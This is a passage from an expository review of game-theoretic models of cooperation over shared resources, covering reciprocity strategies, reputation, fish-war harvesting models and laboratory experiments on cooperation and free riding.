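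In one game, any defection on the good resource leads to the poor one, which recovers after one round whatever the players do. Informed players learned to cooperate consistently, while uninformed players mostly defected. Uninformed players can protect cooperation only with ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, which resumes cooperation after a round of mutual defection. By then the resource is good again, so an ALLD player earns 1.8 every second round, or 0.9 per round, while cooperators earn 0.8. Informed players can wait and resume cooperation only on the poor resource, so an ALLD player earns 1.3 every second round, or 0.65 per round, which is less than cooperators earn.

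The result reversed under a slightly different rule, in which the poor resource recovered only when at least one player cooperated. Ordinary win-stay, lose-shift was then stable even when players didn't know the state, and uninformed players cooperated more than informed ones. Informed players had many more strategies available. Some differed from win-stay, lose-shift only in situations that rarely arose, so they could spread by chance, and a few of these allowed defectors to invade.

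Knowing the state of the resource also did harm when the resource recovered slowly. When mutual cooperation had a 20% chance of restoring it, nearly all uninformed players used win-stay, lose-shift. Many informed players used a more ambitious version, which keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation only if the resource is good. They therefore stopped cooperating on a poor resource before it had time to recover, and ALLD players took over part of the time.

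Kleshnina and colleagues examined all 64 games in which the current state and the players' moves determine the next state with certainty. Information about the state made no difference in 21 of them and usually helped in the rest. Ignorance brought a sizeable advantage in only two. A manager who publishes stock assessments is therefore more likely to help than to harm, although the exceptions involve a realistic kind of resource, one that recovers only with some effort from users.

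### Estimating the partner's strategy

A player could try to work out the partner's whole strategy instead of copying the partner's last move. Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, study a player who at first treats every reactive strategy as equally likely, with separate values of p and q for the good and the poor state. After each round, the player updates these beliefs and plays the strategy that now seems most likely to be the partner's.

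Patra and colleagues compared Bayesian TFT with the 16 deterministic reactive strategies under three rules for recovery. The benefit of cooperating was ten times the cost in the good state and twice the cost in the poor one. Any defection in the good state led to the poor one. Relationships lasted ten rounds on average.

| The poor state recovers | Strategies that Bayesian TFT outcompetes |
|---|---|
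| only if both cooperate | 10 of 16 |
| if at least one cooperates | 8 of 16 |
| always | 9 of 16 |

The successful opponents included ordinary TFT and ALLC. Two Bayesian players occasionally defect against each other while they are still learning, which lowers their payoff. ALLC players avoid this loss because they always cooperate, but they are vulnerable to ALLD.

Populations that started from universal defection cooperated much more when Bayesian TFT was available, and the resource was more often in its good state. But Patra and colleagues left out every reactive strategy that returns cooperation in the good state, to isolate the effect of Bayesian TFT. The runs show that Bayesian TFT can displace selfish strategies, but not that it would survive alongside ordinary reciprocators, which would also do well with benefits of ten times the cost.

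### Taking turns

Herders who share a pasture may decide at different times. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* by Sun, Su and Wang (2025), two players move in turn, and the state depends on the last two moves. With b1 = 2, b2 = 1.5 and c = 1, populations of 50 cooperated 48% of the time when the state responded to their moves, compared with 28% when it was always good and 13% when it was always poor.

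These cooperation rates are well below the near-full cooperation in the example of Hilbe and colleagues, though the payoffs and the set of strategies also differ. In direct comparisons, players who took turns usually cooperated less than players who moved simultaneously. Sun and colleagues say this is partly because the two players may face different states within one round, so a defector can shift some of the damage onto the other. Taking turns did better in a narrow range of cases, where a new defection always harmed the resource but cooperation afterwards sometimes repaired it.

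Sun and colleagues also identify which strategies are partner strategies. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, use this term for strategies that are never the first to defect and that can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. If a defection in either of the last two moves always leads to the poor state, a (1, q) player is a partner under exactly the two limits derived above for simultaneous moves. Turn-taking therefore makes cooperation evolve less often without reducing the amount of forgiveness it can tolerate. Once b1 − b2 exceeds c, every strategy that continues cooperating after mutual cooperation is a partner strategy. In a fixed game with b = 2 and c = 1, fewer than 89% of these strategies are partners.

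### Players who learn from their own experience

The players in these models mostly copy others. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead study players who learn from their own payoffs by reinforcement learning. Each player estimates the long-run value of both moves in every situation it can recognise. It usually chooses the move with the higher estimate and sometimes tries the other. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts compared with the current one.

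In their version of the two-state game, the learners see the state of the resource and nothing else, so they can't reciprocate. Cooperating in both states is stable if

γ > c/(b1 − b2).

A learner who defects while the partner cooperates saves c now but loses b1 − b2 in the next round, and that loss is discounted by γ. Cooperating is therefore better only if γ(b1 − b2) > c, which is the condition for ALLC players to resist defectors with discounting added. When b1 = 2, b2 = 1.2 and c = 1, γ would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible because γ cannot be greater than 1. Players who copied one another learned to cooperate with these payoffs because they responded to their partner's moves.

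With b1 = 5, b2 = 2 and c = 1, any γ above one third is enough. In simulations with γ at 0.999, learners who defected at first consistently learned to cooperate in both states. Another stable rule, cooperating in the good state and defecting in the poor one, requires only γ > c/b1. This rule breaks down easily, because a single exploratory defection leaves both learners defecting on a poor resource.

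Learners who see each other's last moves in a fixed game don't settle on tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a learner does better by always cooperating if γ is above c/b and by always defecting if it is below. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if γ exceeds c/(b − c), so it also fails in a fixed game with b = 2 and c = 1, where γ would have to exceed 1.

Stability doesn't guarantee that learners reach cooperation, because defecting in both states is also stable. In the simulations, learning from small samples of experience helped, because chance runs of good outcomes occasionally led learners to stop defecting. Deliberate experimentation can have a similar effect, according to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), from the same group. Without exploration, learners in a prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback may stay trapped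 in defection. A moderate tendency to explore weakens their preference for defecting, which keeps the resource in its good state more often and raises the value of cooperating. At intermediate levels of exploration, learners who care enough about the future reach cooperation from any starting point.

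## Groups of users and stocks that can be fished out

When two herders share a pasture, one who retaliates by adding a cow harms only the neighbour who overused it, but when ten share it, the extra cow also harms the eight who held back. Real commons also differ from the earlier models because fish, trees and grass grow at their own pace, and users can run a stock down so far that it recovers very slowly or not at all. Retaliating by overuse then destroys part of the stock the users are trying to protect.

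### Reacting to a whole group

Suppose m herders share a pasture. Holding back costs a herder c and produces a benefit b, which the other m − 1 herders share equally. Each herder holds back with probability q, plus r times the share of the others who held back last season. With two herders this is the reactive strategy (p, q). If one herder holds back in a share x of all seasons and the others in a share y, then

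y = q + r[x + (m − 2)y]/(m − 1).

The herder's payoff is by − cx, as it was for pairs. Solving for y shows that holding back pays if

r > c(m − 1)/[b + c(m − 2)].

For two herders the condition is the familiar r > c/b. In a larger group each neighbour gives the herder's move a weight of only 1/(m − 1), so the response is weaker. The neighbours also respond to one another, which passes on some of the effect, but not enough to offset the smaller weight. The table gives the results for b = 2 and c = 1. Its last column assumes that herders fail to return cooperation 1% of the time (p = 0.99) and forgive defection as much as the condition allows.

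| Herders | Responsiveness must exceed | Forgiveness must stay below | Highest cooperation rate with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0% |

A hundred herders would have to respond to defection so strictly that their own mistakes would end cooperation. Simulations also suggest that cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* examines a family of strategies that includes ALLC, ALLD, generous strategies and a group version of TFT, in which a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of others who cooperated. In small groups, these strategies evolve much as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. In larger groups, the generous ones tend to become unstable, and selfish behaviour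 takes over.

### How many others must cooperate

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied a different rule in *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988). A player cooperates in the first round, and after that only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. In the strictest version, all of the others must have cooperated.

In groups that use the strictest version, a lone defector earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore withstands defectors if the chance of another round, w, is at least c/b, whatever the size of the group. Getting started is much harder. A strict reciprocator loses c in the first round and gains b − c in each later round only if all m − 1 others are also strict reciprocators. If reciprocators make up a share x of the population and groups form at random, they do better than defectors when

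x^(m−1) × (b − c)w/(1 − w) > c.

When m = 2, this is the invasion barrier for TFT from an earlier section. The next table again uses b = 2 and c = 1.

| Group size | Share needed if relationships last 10 rounds | Share needed if they last 100 rounds | Average rounds until someone makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1% | 50 |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 34 |
| 5 | 58% | 32% | 20 |
| 10 | 78% | 60% | 10 |
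| 20 | 89% | 79% | 5 |

The last column assumes that each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time. In a pair of TFT players, a mistake causes them to take turns defecting. In a group of three or more strict reciprocators, everyone is defecting two rounds after the mistake, and no one resumes cooperating.

A more tolerant rule survives mistakes and becomes established more easily, but defectors can invade. If nine players keep cooperating when one does not, the defector gets the full benefit in every round without contributing. Defectors then spread until many groups fall below the threshold.

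Boyd and Richerson also asked whether reciprocators could become established if they met one another more often than by chance, as relatives do. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise the results of such models as showing that selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups of more than about ten unless relatedness is very high. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, later found that the 1988 model had overestimated the relatedness required. That model assumed that every member of a band had the same independent chance of being a fellow reciprocator. In reality, migration between larger language groups is limited, so reciprocators are common in some of these groups and absent from others, and bands with many reciprocators form more often than the model allowed.

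Group size still has a severe effect. The table gives the number of rounds that rare reciprocators need under the 2014 formulas when b is four times c and the benefit each cooperator produces is shared by the whole group, including the cooperator. The two levels of relatedness are published genetic estimates for present-day foragers.

| Band | Players who must keep cooperating | Relatedness 0.07 | Relatedness 0.01 |
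|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 3 | 7 rounds | about 400 rounds |
| 40 people | 10 | 56 rounds | about 5 million rounds |

Even where these tolerant reciprocators spread, they remain a minority, and many bands don't sustain cooperation. Strategies that require most of the band to cooperate would produce more cooperation, but they can hardly ever spread when they start out rare. Boyd and colleagues conclude that punishing individual non-cooperators explains widespread cooperation better than withdrawing cooperation does, since a few punishers can be enough to keep everyone cooperating.

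Reviews disagree about whether group size limits cooperation. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better*, argue that partners' responses to a player's past behaviour weaken so quickly as groups grow that reciprocity alone can't sustain cooperation in very large ones. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* maintains that cooperation is feasible at any scale, and that the problem is which of many possible equilibria a society reaches. The strict reciprocators above fit both views. They can resist defectors in a group of any size, but nearly everyone in a group of twenty would already have to be one for cooperation to take hold. They also have to avoid mistakes, and the view that cooperation is feasible at any scale is weakest on this point.

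### Cooperating after a unanimous round

Some strategies recover from mistakes in groups. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, studied a population of 100 players whose strategies could evolve into any rule based on how many group members, themselves included, cooperated in the last round. Groups had two to ten players, games lasted 25 rounds on average, and players made mistakes 5% of the time. The most successful rule was All-or-None, in which a player cooperates only after a round in which everyone made the same move. With two players, this is win-stay, lose-shift. In larger groups, it still recovers from a mistake after one round of mutual defection and still prevents ALLC from invading.

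If players multiply their contributions by F and share the result among the m members, a permanent defector among All-or-None players gets F(m − 1)/m in every second round, and mutual cooperators get F − 1 in every round. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

F ≥ 2m/(m + 1).

The requirement is 1.33 for a pair and never rises above 2, so the temptation to defect hardly grows with the group. Mistakes remain a problem because a round is unanimous only if nobody errs. At a 5% error rate, two All-or-None players cooperate 86% of the time and ten cooperate 59% of the time. With 100 players, a 1% error rate reduces cooperation to 37%.

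The experiment also kept the loss from contributing small. In the main runs, F rose with group size so that each contributor got back 85% of their contribution in any group, and a group of ten turned each unit into 8.5. By contrast, a herder who removes a cow from a crowded pasture gets back a smaller share of the benefit the more neighbours there are. All-or-None also needs enough players using it at the start, since ALLD wins when All-or-None is rare.

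*Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* finds that cooperation is generally harder to sustain when a game has more players, but easier when those players are drawn from a larger population. A large society may therefore do better if it divides its commons among many small groups than if everybody shares a single pasture.

### Reputation

Herders who know who overused the pasture can avoid punishing the innocent. They can refuse to help the overuser elsewhere, even if they have never dealt with that herder before. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with the resource equation from the one-shot model. Players meet strangers and use ALLC, ALLD or a discriminating strategy that cooperates only with partners in good standing. An observer judges each move and shares the verdict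 with the whole group.

Under all four norms in the model, helping a good partner is good and refusing one is bad. The norms have different rules for partners in bad standing.

| Norm | Helping a bad partner | Refusing a bad partner | Cooperation if everyone discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 94% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 94% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 33% |
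| Scoring | good | bad | 33% |

The last column follows from the model's equations with its 2% rates of mistaken defection and mistaken judgement. Under shunning and scoring, a discriminator who refuses a bad partner gets a bad reputation, so one mistake damages the reputations of people who respond to it correctly. With θ = 2, the resource grows only if players cooperate more than a third of the time, and populations of discriminators under these two norms narrowly fail to maintain it.

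The payoffs reward restraint on a depleted resource and overuse on a full one. A cooperator earns (2n − 1)c less than a defector, so cooperators earn more when the resource level n is below one half. Without reputations, the players' strategies and the resource would cycle endlessly, as in the one-shot model. With reputations and b = 2c, discriminators on a permanently full resource beat defectors only if they start with more than 53% of the population. They don't need this initial majority when the resource responds to use, because defectors deplete it to less than half, where even rare discriminators do better than defectors. By the time the resource is full again, discriminators are numerous enough for reputation to protect them.

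In simulations with b = 3c and θ = 3, where all three strategies were available under stern judging, the population always ended up discriminating on a full resource. But if b is only 1.01 times c, discriminators can't resist defectors when the resource is full, because they lose more through their mistakes than defectors lose, and the system cycles. Under shunning, the system can also oscillate between discriminators and ALLC if θ is small.

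These results depend on scarcity making restraint profitable. If restraint always lowered a user's payoff by c, the resource would never help discriminators get started, and they would still need to start as 53% of the population. Reputation also works only if people can find out who did what, which is easier on a village pasture than at sea.

### The fish war

Two countries that fish the same waters can often see how many fish remain, but not what the other's boats are doing. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled this with a stock that has its own growth law. Each country's catch depends on the current stock, not on the other's past behaviour, so there is no reciprocity.

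In this model, x is the size of the stock rather than a cooperation rate. The stock left after the catch, z, grows to z^a by the next year, where a is between 0 and 1. An unfished stock settles at 1. Each country's yearly utility is the logarithm of its catch, so doubling the catch always adds the same amount of utility. Next year's utility counts δ times as much as this year's.

If the countries manage the stock together, they leave a share aδ of it in the sea each year. A country that fishes for itself applies the same rule to whatever the other leaves, and so takes a share 1 − aδ of that. When both do this, each takes a share k of the stock with k = (1 − k)(1 − aδ). Together they leave only aδ/(2 − aδ). The steady stocks are

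joint management: x = (aδ)^(a/(1−a))

separate fishing: x = [aδ/(2 − aδ)]^(a/(1−a)).

With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the countries leave 45% of the stock under joint management and 29% when each fishes for itself, which gives steady stocks of 0.45 and 0.29. Each country's yearly catch is 0.124 under joint management and 0.103 when each fishes for itself, even though the countries then take a larger share of the stock.

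*Fish Wars* extends the game to any number of countries and to coalitions. If m countries fish separately, they leave a share aδ/[m − (m − 1)aδ] of the stock. The table shows the steady stock for a fast-growing species (a = 0.5) and a slow-growing one (a = 0.8), both with δ = 0.9.

| Countries fishing separately | Share of the stock caught (a = 0.5) | Steady stock (a = 0.5) | Steady stock (a = 0.8) |
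|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or any number managing jointly | 55% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.002 |

The stock never disappears completely, because small stocks grow back quickly under this growth law. If joint managers took over the fast-growing species after it had fallen to 0.01, it would recover to 0.35 within four years, even with fishing. Many real stocks recover far more slowly.

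### Threats of overfishing

Countries can do better if they base their catches on past behavior. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) adds this possibility to the same fishery. The countries agree to fish lightly, and if either breaks the agreement, both go back to fishing as they would if they ignored the past. Economists call this a trigger strategy. The threat is credible because a country that expects the other to fish in its own interest does best by doing the same.

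With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 again, each country takes 27.5% of the stock under the agreement. A country that cheats does best to take 40%, which leaves 33% in the sea instead of 45%. Even allowing for the smaller stock in later years, it gains as much as it would from an 11% larger catch in that one year. It then loses the equivalent of about 10% of a year's catch in each year of separate fishing. These losses count for less because they begin a year later, so one year of punishment isn't quite enough to deter cheating, but two years are. If the punishment lasts forever, the agreement holds when δ is above about 0.55 and fails when countries care less about the future than that.

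Unlike a reactive player, a country that follows a trigger strategy may respond to a single violation for years, and its response may vary with the stock. Retaliating in a fishery also reduces the country's own future catches along with the offender's, whereas a reactive player who retaliates on an unchanging pasture saves c.

Both countries would therefore be better off if they skipped the punishment and resumed the agreement at once. But if each expects the other to do that, either can cheat without being punished. So Cave looks for agreements that hold even when countries can renegotiate. He concludes that threats can make all the countries better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation remains possible.

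A shorter and harsher punishment reduces this waste. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) studies three or more users who can observe the stock but not each other's catches. When the stock is lower than it should be, they know that somebody cheated but not who. They all overfish for one period, at a loss, then let the stock recover and resume cooperation. They accept the loss because anyone who refuses to join in restarts the punishment. The loss is just large enough to cancel the value of the cooperation that follows, so a cheat's payoff once the cheating is detected is zero. No punishment can be worse, because a user can always stop fishing and earn zero.

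The number of users affects cooperation in two opposite ways. With more users, each has a smaller share of the gains from cooperation, which makes cheating more attractive. But more users also share the work of punishment, so each needs to overfish less to carry it out. In a numerical example by Tarui and colleagues, four users could sustain cooperation more easily than three, though cooperation became harder again as the group grew further. *Cooperation in the commons (2006)* covers the easier case in which users can see who cheated and punish only that user. In both models, one can calculate the range of discount rates, growth rates, prices and group sizes that allow full cooperation.

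### When the stock is nearly gone

In the fish war, the strength of the threat of punishment doesn't depend on the size of the stock, because the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment are both proportional changes in the catch, and a small stock grows back quickly. Fisheries with other costs and growth laws behave differently.

If fish become more expensive to catch as they become rare, cheating is less tempting on a depleted stock, so Tarui and colleagues need to check only that cheating doesn't pay when the stock is at its natural maximum. But with these costs, a threat to fish the stock to extinction isn't credible, because nobody would profit from catching the last fish.

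The danger of fishing out a stock is greatest when fish are cheap to catch and a small stock grows slowly. Suppose two countries care only about the number of tonnes they catch, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. A stock of at least 50 tonnes after fishing grows back to 100 tonnes by the next year, and anything smaller grows by 5% a year. At 100 tonnes, each country can take 25 tonnes a year forever, which is worth 250 tonnes today. A country that cheats takes 75 tonnes and leaves nothing, so the threat of losing the fishery is more than enough to deter cheating.

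If the stock has fallen to 10 tonnes, the countries would have to stop fishing for 34 years before each could take 25 tonnes again. That prospect is worth only about 7 tonnes to each country today, while either could take all 10 tonnes now. Waiting would still be worth almost 14 tonnes to the two countries together, but neither can rely on the other to wait. The agreement stops working once the stock falls to about 15 tonnes.

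| Stock | Value to each country of holding back | Value of taking everything the other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 250 | 75 |
| 20 tonnes | 30 | 20 |
| 10 tonnes | 7 | 10 |

In some models, the countries can still return to an agreement when the stock is slightly below the critical level. They fish more than would be best for both, but lightly enough for the stock to grow, and adopt the agreement once the stock reaches the critical level. If the stock is far below that level, even this may not be possible.

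Extinction can also be an equilibrium at 100 tonnes. If one country will take all the fish it can, any fish the other leaves will be gone by next year, so the other does best to take as many as it can too. Each gets 50 tonnes and the fishery ends, though restraint would have been worth 250 tonnes to each. This equilibrium also makes the threat of extinction credible, because each country would carry it out if it expected the other to. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger's *Harvesting the Commons* models users who respond only to the current stock and pay a cost to harvest it, and uses the model to interpret the collapse of past societies.

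Limits on fishing capacity can remove the extinction equilibrium. If neither country could catch more than 40 tonnes a year, a country whose neighbour always fished at full capacity could take 10 tonnes and leave 50 in the sea every year. That would be worth 100 tonnes to it, while joining in the overfishing would be worth less than 60, because the stock would be down to about 21 tonnes a year later. A smaller fleet thus protects the stock even if the countries don't trust each other, as long as at least one of them expects to keep fishing there for years.

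## What people do in experiments and in real commons

Threats and favours protect a shared stock only if its users respond to one another. Economists study whether they do by paying people to play repeated games in the laboratory, and by comparing the condition of the trees in a real forest with the behaviour of the people who share it.

### The strategies people choose

In a typical experiment, two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and a random draw after each round gives them another with probability w, as defined in the earlier sections. Most experimenters record only the moves, and several strategies can produce the same moves. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had subjects reveal their strategies. Three simple ones made up most of the choices: ALLD, TFT and grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the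 first defection and then defects for good. The mix varied systematically with the game's parameters.

Cooperation rates also change as the condition wr > c/b predicts. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, review experiments in which people cooperated more when another round was more likely or when cooperation paid more, and less when they knew which round was the last. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, found that subjects generally predicted the other player's moves accurately, though they were a little too pessimistic early in games of indefinite length.

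Unlike ALLD and TFT, grim trigger isn't on the unit square, because a grim player who has started defecting won't cooperate again when the partner does. The popularity of these three strategies supports Nowak's assumption that new strategies are often all-or-nothing, and is evidence against the small steps of adaptive dynamics. Someone who gives up on ALLD probably switches to TFT rather than becoming slightly more forgiving. Such jumps would take a population off the circular arc it follows in the model of Mandal and colleagues.

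Short experiments make grim trigger look safer than it would be on a pasture. With w = 0.75, a relationship lasts four rounds on average. If each player makes the wrong move once in a hundred rounds, only about one relationship in 13 contains a mistake. Over 50 grazing seasons, nearly two in three would contain one, and after the first mistake two herders playing grim trigger would overuse the pasture for the remaining seasons.

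### A game that improves when both cooperate

Vespa and Wilson tested whether people cooperate more when their moves determine the next round's game. In their experiment, 252 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each played 15 repeated games with changing, anonymous partners and w = 0.75. Every round was a prisoner's dilemma in either a low or a high state. Mutual cooperation paid each player 100 cents in the low state and 180 in the high state, while mutual defection paid 60 and 150.

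For some subjects, the state never changed during a game. For others, it started low and was then low or high at random. For the rest, mutual cooperation raised a low state to high, mutual defection lowered a high state to low, and the state stayed the same if only one player defected.

Each rule came in an easy and a difficult version. In the high state of the difficult version, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 cents more than in the easy version, and the cooperator earned 50 cents less.

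Grim trigger is the strongest deterrent available in these games. If the state is fixed at high, a player who defects loses 30 cents a round for an expected three more rounds, or 90 cents in total, so defecting pays only if the temptation payoff is above 270 cents. By the same reasoning, the limit is 285 cents when the state is random. It rises to about 470 cents when the state depends on the players' moves, because defectors then end up in the low state. The temptation payoff in the difficult version was above the first two limits but not the third. In theory, then, the extra temptation should destroy high-state cooperation except where moves determine the state.

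The table gives the cooperation rates in the last five games, when subjects had experience.

| How the state changes | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60% | 35% |
| At random | 56% | 38% |
| By the players' moves | 63% | 61% |

The extra temptation lowered cooperation by 25 and 18 percentage points under the first two rules, and by a statistically insignificant 2 points under the third. This is good evidence for the mechanism that Hilbe and colleagues describe, in which a defector loses both the partner's cooperation and the better game. But people cooperated much less than the players in those simulations, who cooperated almost all the time. People in the experiment also cooperated in 21% to 26% of high-state rounds in the two difficult versions where no equilibrium supports cooperation.

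### Answering the partner or the state

Vespa and Wilson also measured how subjects responded to their partner's last move. The next table includes only subjects who had cooperated up to that point.

| How the state changes | Version and state | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | easy, low | 98% | 31% | 0.67 |
| Fixed | easy, high | 99% | 16% | 0.82 |
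| At random | difficult, high | 62% | 31% | 0.30 |
| By moves | easy, high | 96% | 24% | 0.72 |
| By moves | difficult, high | 97% | 17% | 0.80 |

The last column gives the estimated responsiveness r of people who start out cooperating. Except in the third row, where cooperation isn't an equilibrium, these subjects behaved much like generous tit-for-tat players. In the two games that depended on moves, their average strategies were 0.25 and 0.17 from tit-for-tat. But other subjects defected from the start. In those two games, only 58% and 49% of cases began with mutual cooperation followed by another cooperative move from the subject, so the averages don't describe the uniform population that adaptive dynamics assumes.

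The figures also can't distinguish TFT from grim trigger, since both defect immediately after a partner's first defection. They do show that the typical cooperator in the fixed low state was strict enough to make cooperation earn more than constant defection. Subjects forgave 31% of defections, and constant defection would have earned more only if they had forgiven over 49%.

Subjects may also have responded to the state itself. When the state depended on moves, grim trigger matched 82% of choices in the first five rounds of the easy version and 74% in the difficult one. The best rule based only on the state matched 65% and 61%. By the fifth round the gap in the easy version had narrowed, to 84% against 79%. The state had by then become a record of whether the pair had cooperated, so someone who cooperated only in the high state was partly reciprocating without looking at the partner's moves.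 Any study of a real commons has the same difficulty telling the two responses apart, because a herder who overuses a thin pasture may be reacting to the grass or to the neighbours who thinned it.

Subjects didn't treat the two states as separate problems either. The low state had the same payoffs in both versions, but when the state was fixed at low, 55% of pairs began with mutual cooperation in the easy version and 32% in the difficult one. There was no significant difference at the start of the session. The gap appeared as subjects gained experience of the high state, and subjects who had encountered that state more often cooperated less in the low one.

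The effect was stronger when the state changed within a relationship. In the difficult version with random states, only 43% of the pairs that began by cooperating were still cooperating in round five if they were then in the low state, compared with 79% when the low state was fixed. Defections in the high state had ended cooperation that could have survived in the low state. Models that give players a separate p and q for each state do not capture this. On a pasture, herders who come to distrust each other in a season when overuse is very tempting could remain distrustful after it ends.

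### When subjects share a stock

People seem to reciprocate less when they harvest a shared stock. Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, had subjects play a version of the fish war. Strategies that punish past overfishing could have supported efficient use, but subjects found it difficult to cooperate. Even when the gains from cooperation were large, the most common behaviour was consistent with an equilibrium in which each player responds only to the current stock, as the two countries do in Levhari and Mirman's model. Strategies based only on the current stock became less common as the incentive to cooperate grew.

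Two experiments with simpler moves found more reciprocity. *Cooperation in stochastic games* (Kloosterman, 2019) studies a prisoner's dilemma with a random element, in which cooperation depended on beliefs about future games. With experience, subjects cooperated more where those beliefs favoured it. But they based their choices on past moves more than equilibrium theory predicts, and kept cooperating in games where cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) reports that subjects in a two-state prisoner's dilemma readily based their choices on both the state and the recent history of play.

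| Experiment | What subjects mainly responded to |
|---|---|
| Vespa and Wilson, two states | the partner's past moves |
| Kloosterman, random element | the partner's past moves, beyond what equilibrium predicts |
| *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection*, two states | both the partner and the state |
| Vespa, fish war | the stock |

Vespa and Wilson found a similar pattern in their review of other experiments, where strategies that ignore history describe behaviour well in games with many possible states. A likely reason is that defection is obvious when there are only two moves, whereas in a fishery two people may disagree about which catch counts as restrained, and each may be unsure how the other will interpret a small increase. Reactive strategies assume that players already agree on what counts as restraint.

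*An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* had pairs harvest a renewable stock in continuous time, and how aggressively they harvested depended on the initial stock. Play moved towards several different steady states, and simple rules of thumb kept the stock about as high as the best equilibrium would. The paper concludes that a healthy starting stock can improve the outcome. This is at least consistent with the models in which the same strategies preserve a pasture if it starts in good condition but not if it starts in poor condition.

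*The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* varies the regrowth rate instead. In its model, a stock that regrows quickly enough survives in equilibrium without any cooperation, and a slower one doesn't. In the laboratory, fast regrowth was necessary but not sufficient. Groups also needed enough people who had followed a costly rule in an earlier, separate task.

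Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni compared pollution that affects only the current round with pollution that accumulates but decays by half each round, and set the payoffs so that the theoretical benchmarks were identical. Persistence still affected how cooperation changed over time and which strategies people used. *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game* (Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues, 2024) links cooperation to being seen, expecting to meet again, and biophilia (an attraction to living things), all of which lie outside the game.

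### Why imperfect matching lets cooperation decay

Cooperation in groups usually declines over time, even though many members are willing to reciprocate. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, explain why with an experiment on 140 students in Zurich. Each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens. A token placed in a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total.

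In one part of the experiment, each subject filled in a schedule showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. A random draw selected one member of each group whose schedule would apply, so the schedules had real consequences. By this measure, 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no type.

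In the other part, the same people played ten rounds in groups that changed every round and guessed what the others would contribute. The average contribution began at about 8 tokens and fell to about 2.

Most conditional cooperators are imperfect: they give a little less than they expect from others. The average schedule was close to

contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution.

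This is a group version of a reactive strategy. On a scale from 0 to 1, q = 0.05 and r = 0.43, so the long-run cooperation rate, q/(1 − r), is about 8%, or 1.7 tokens. Cooperation falls towards that level from any higher starting point and does not recover.

In the ten rounds, people gave more than their schedules specified. Someone who expected the others to give 10 tokens gave about 7.4 on average. People also adjusted their expectations slowly. Each new expectation was a weighted average of the person's previous expectation (57%) and what the others had just contributed (42%). The next table follows an average group that starts at 8 tokens under three assumptions. The last column combines Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates to calculate the result for the average subject.

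| Round | Everyone matches fully | Everyone follows the average schedule and expects last round's average | Estimated behaviour and expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Each person's shortfall lowers what the others see, which lowers their expectations and then their contributions. Expectations that adjust slowly delay the decline but don't prevent it. Fischbacher and Gächter's fuller simulations, which used each subject's own schedule and the actual groups, tracked the data closely. When they replaced the schedules with full matching, contributions stayed almost level, so growing pessimism didn't cause the decline. When they gave everyone the same average schedule, contributions fell almost as they had before, except in the last rounds, so cooperation can decay even in a group with no free riders.

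By the group condition in the previous section, if the four people stayed together, contributing would pay only if responsiveness were above 0.75. The stated schedules are far below that, and the behaviour in the ten rounds falls just short, with a responsiveness of about 0.74 once expectations have caught up. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups to remove strategic reasons to contribute, so neighbours on a pasture, who will meet again, may do better than their subjects did.

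### Forest users in Ethiopia

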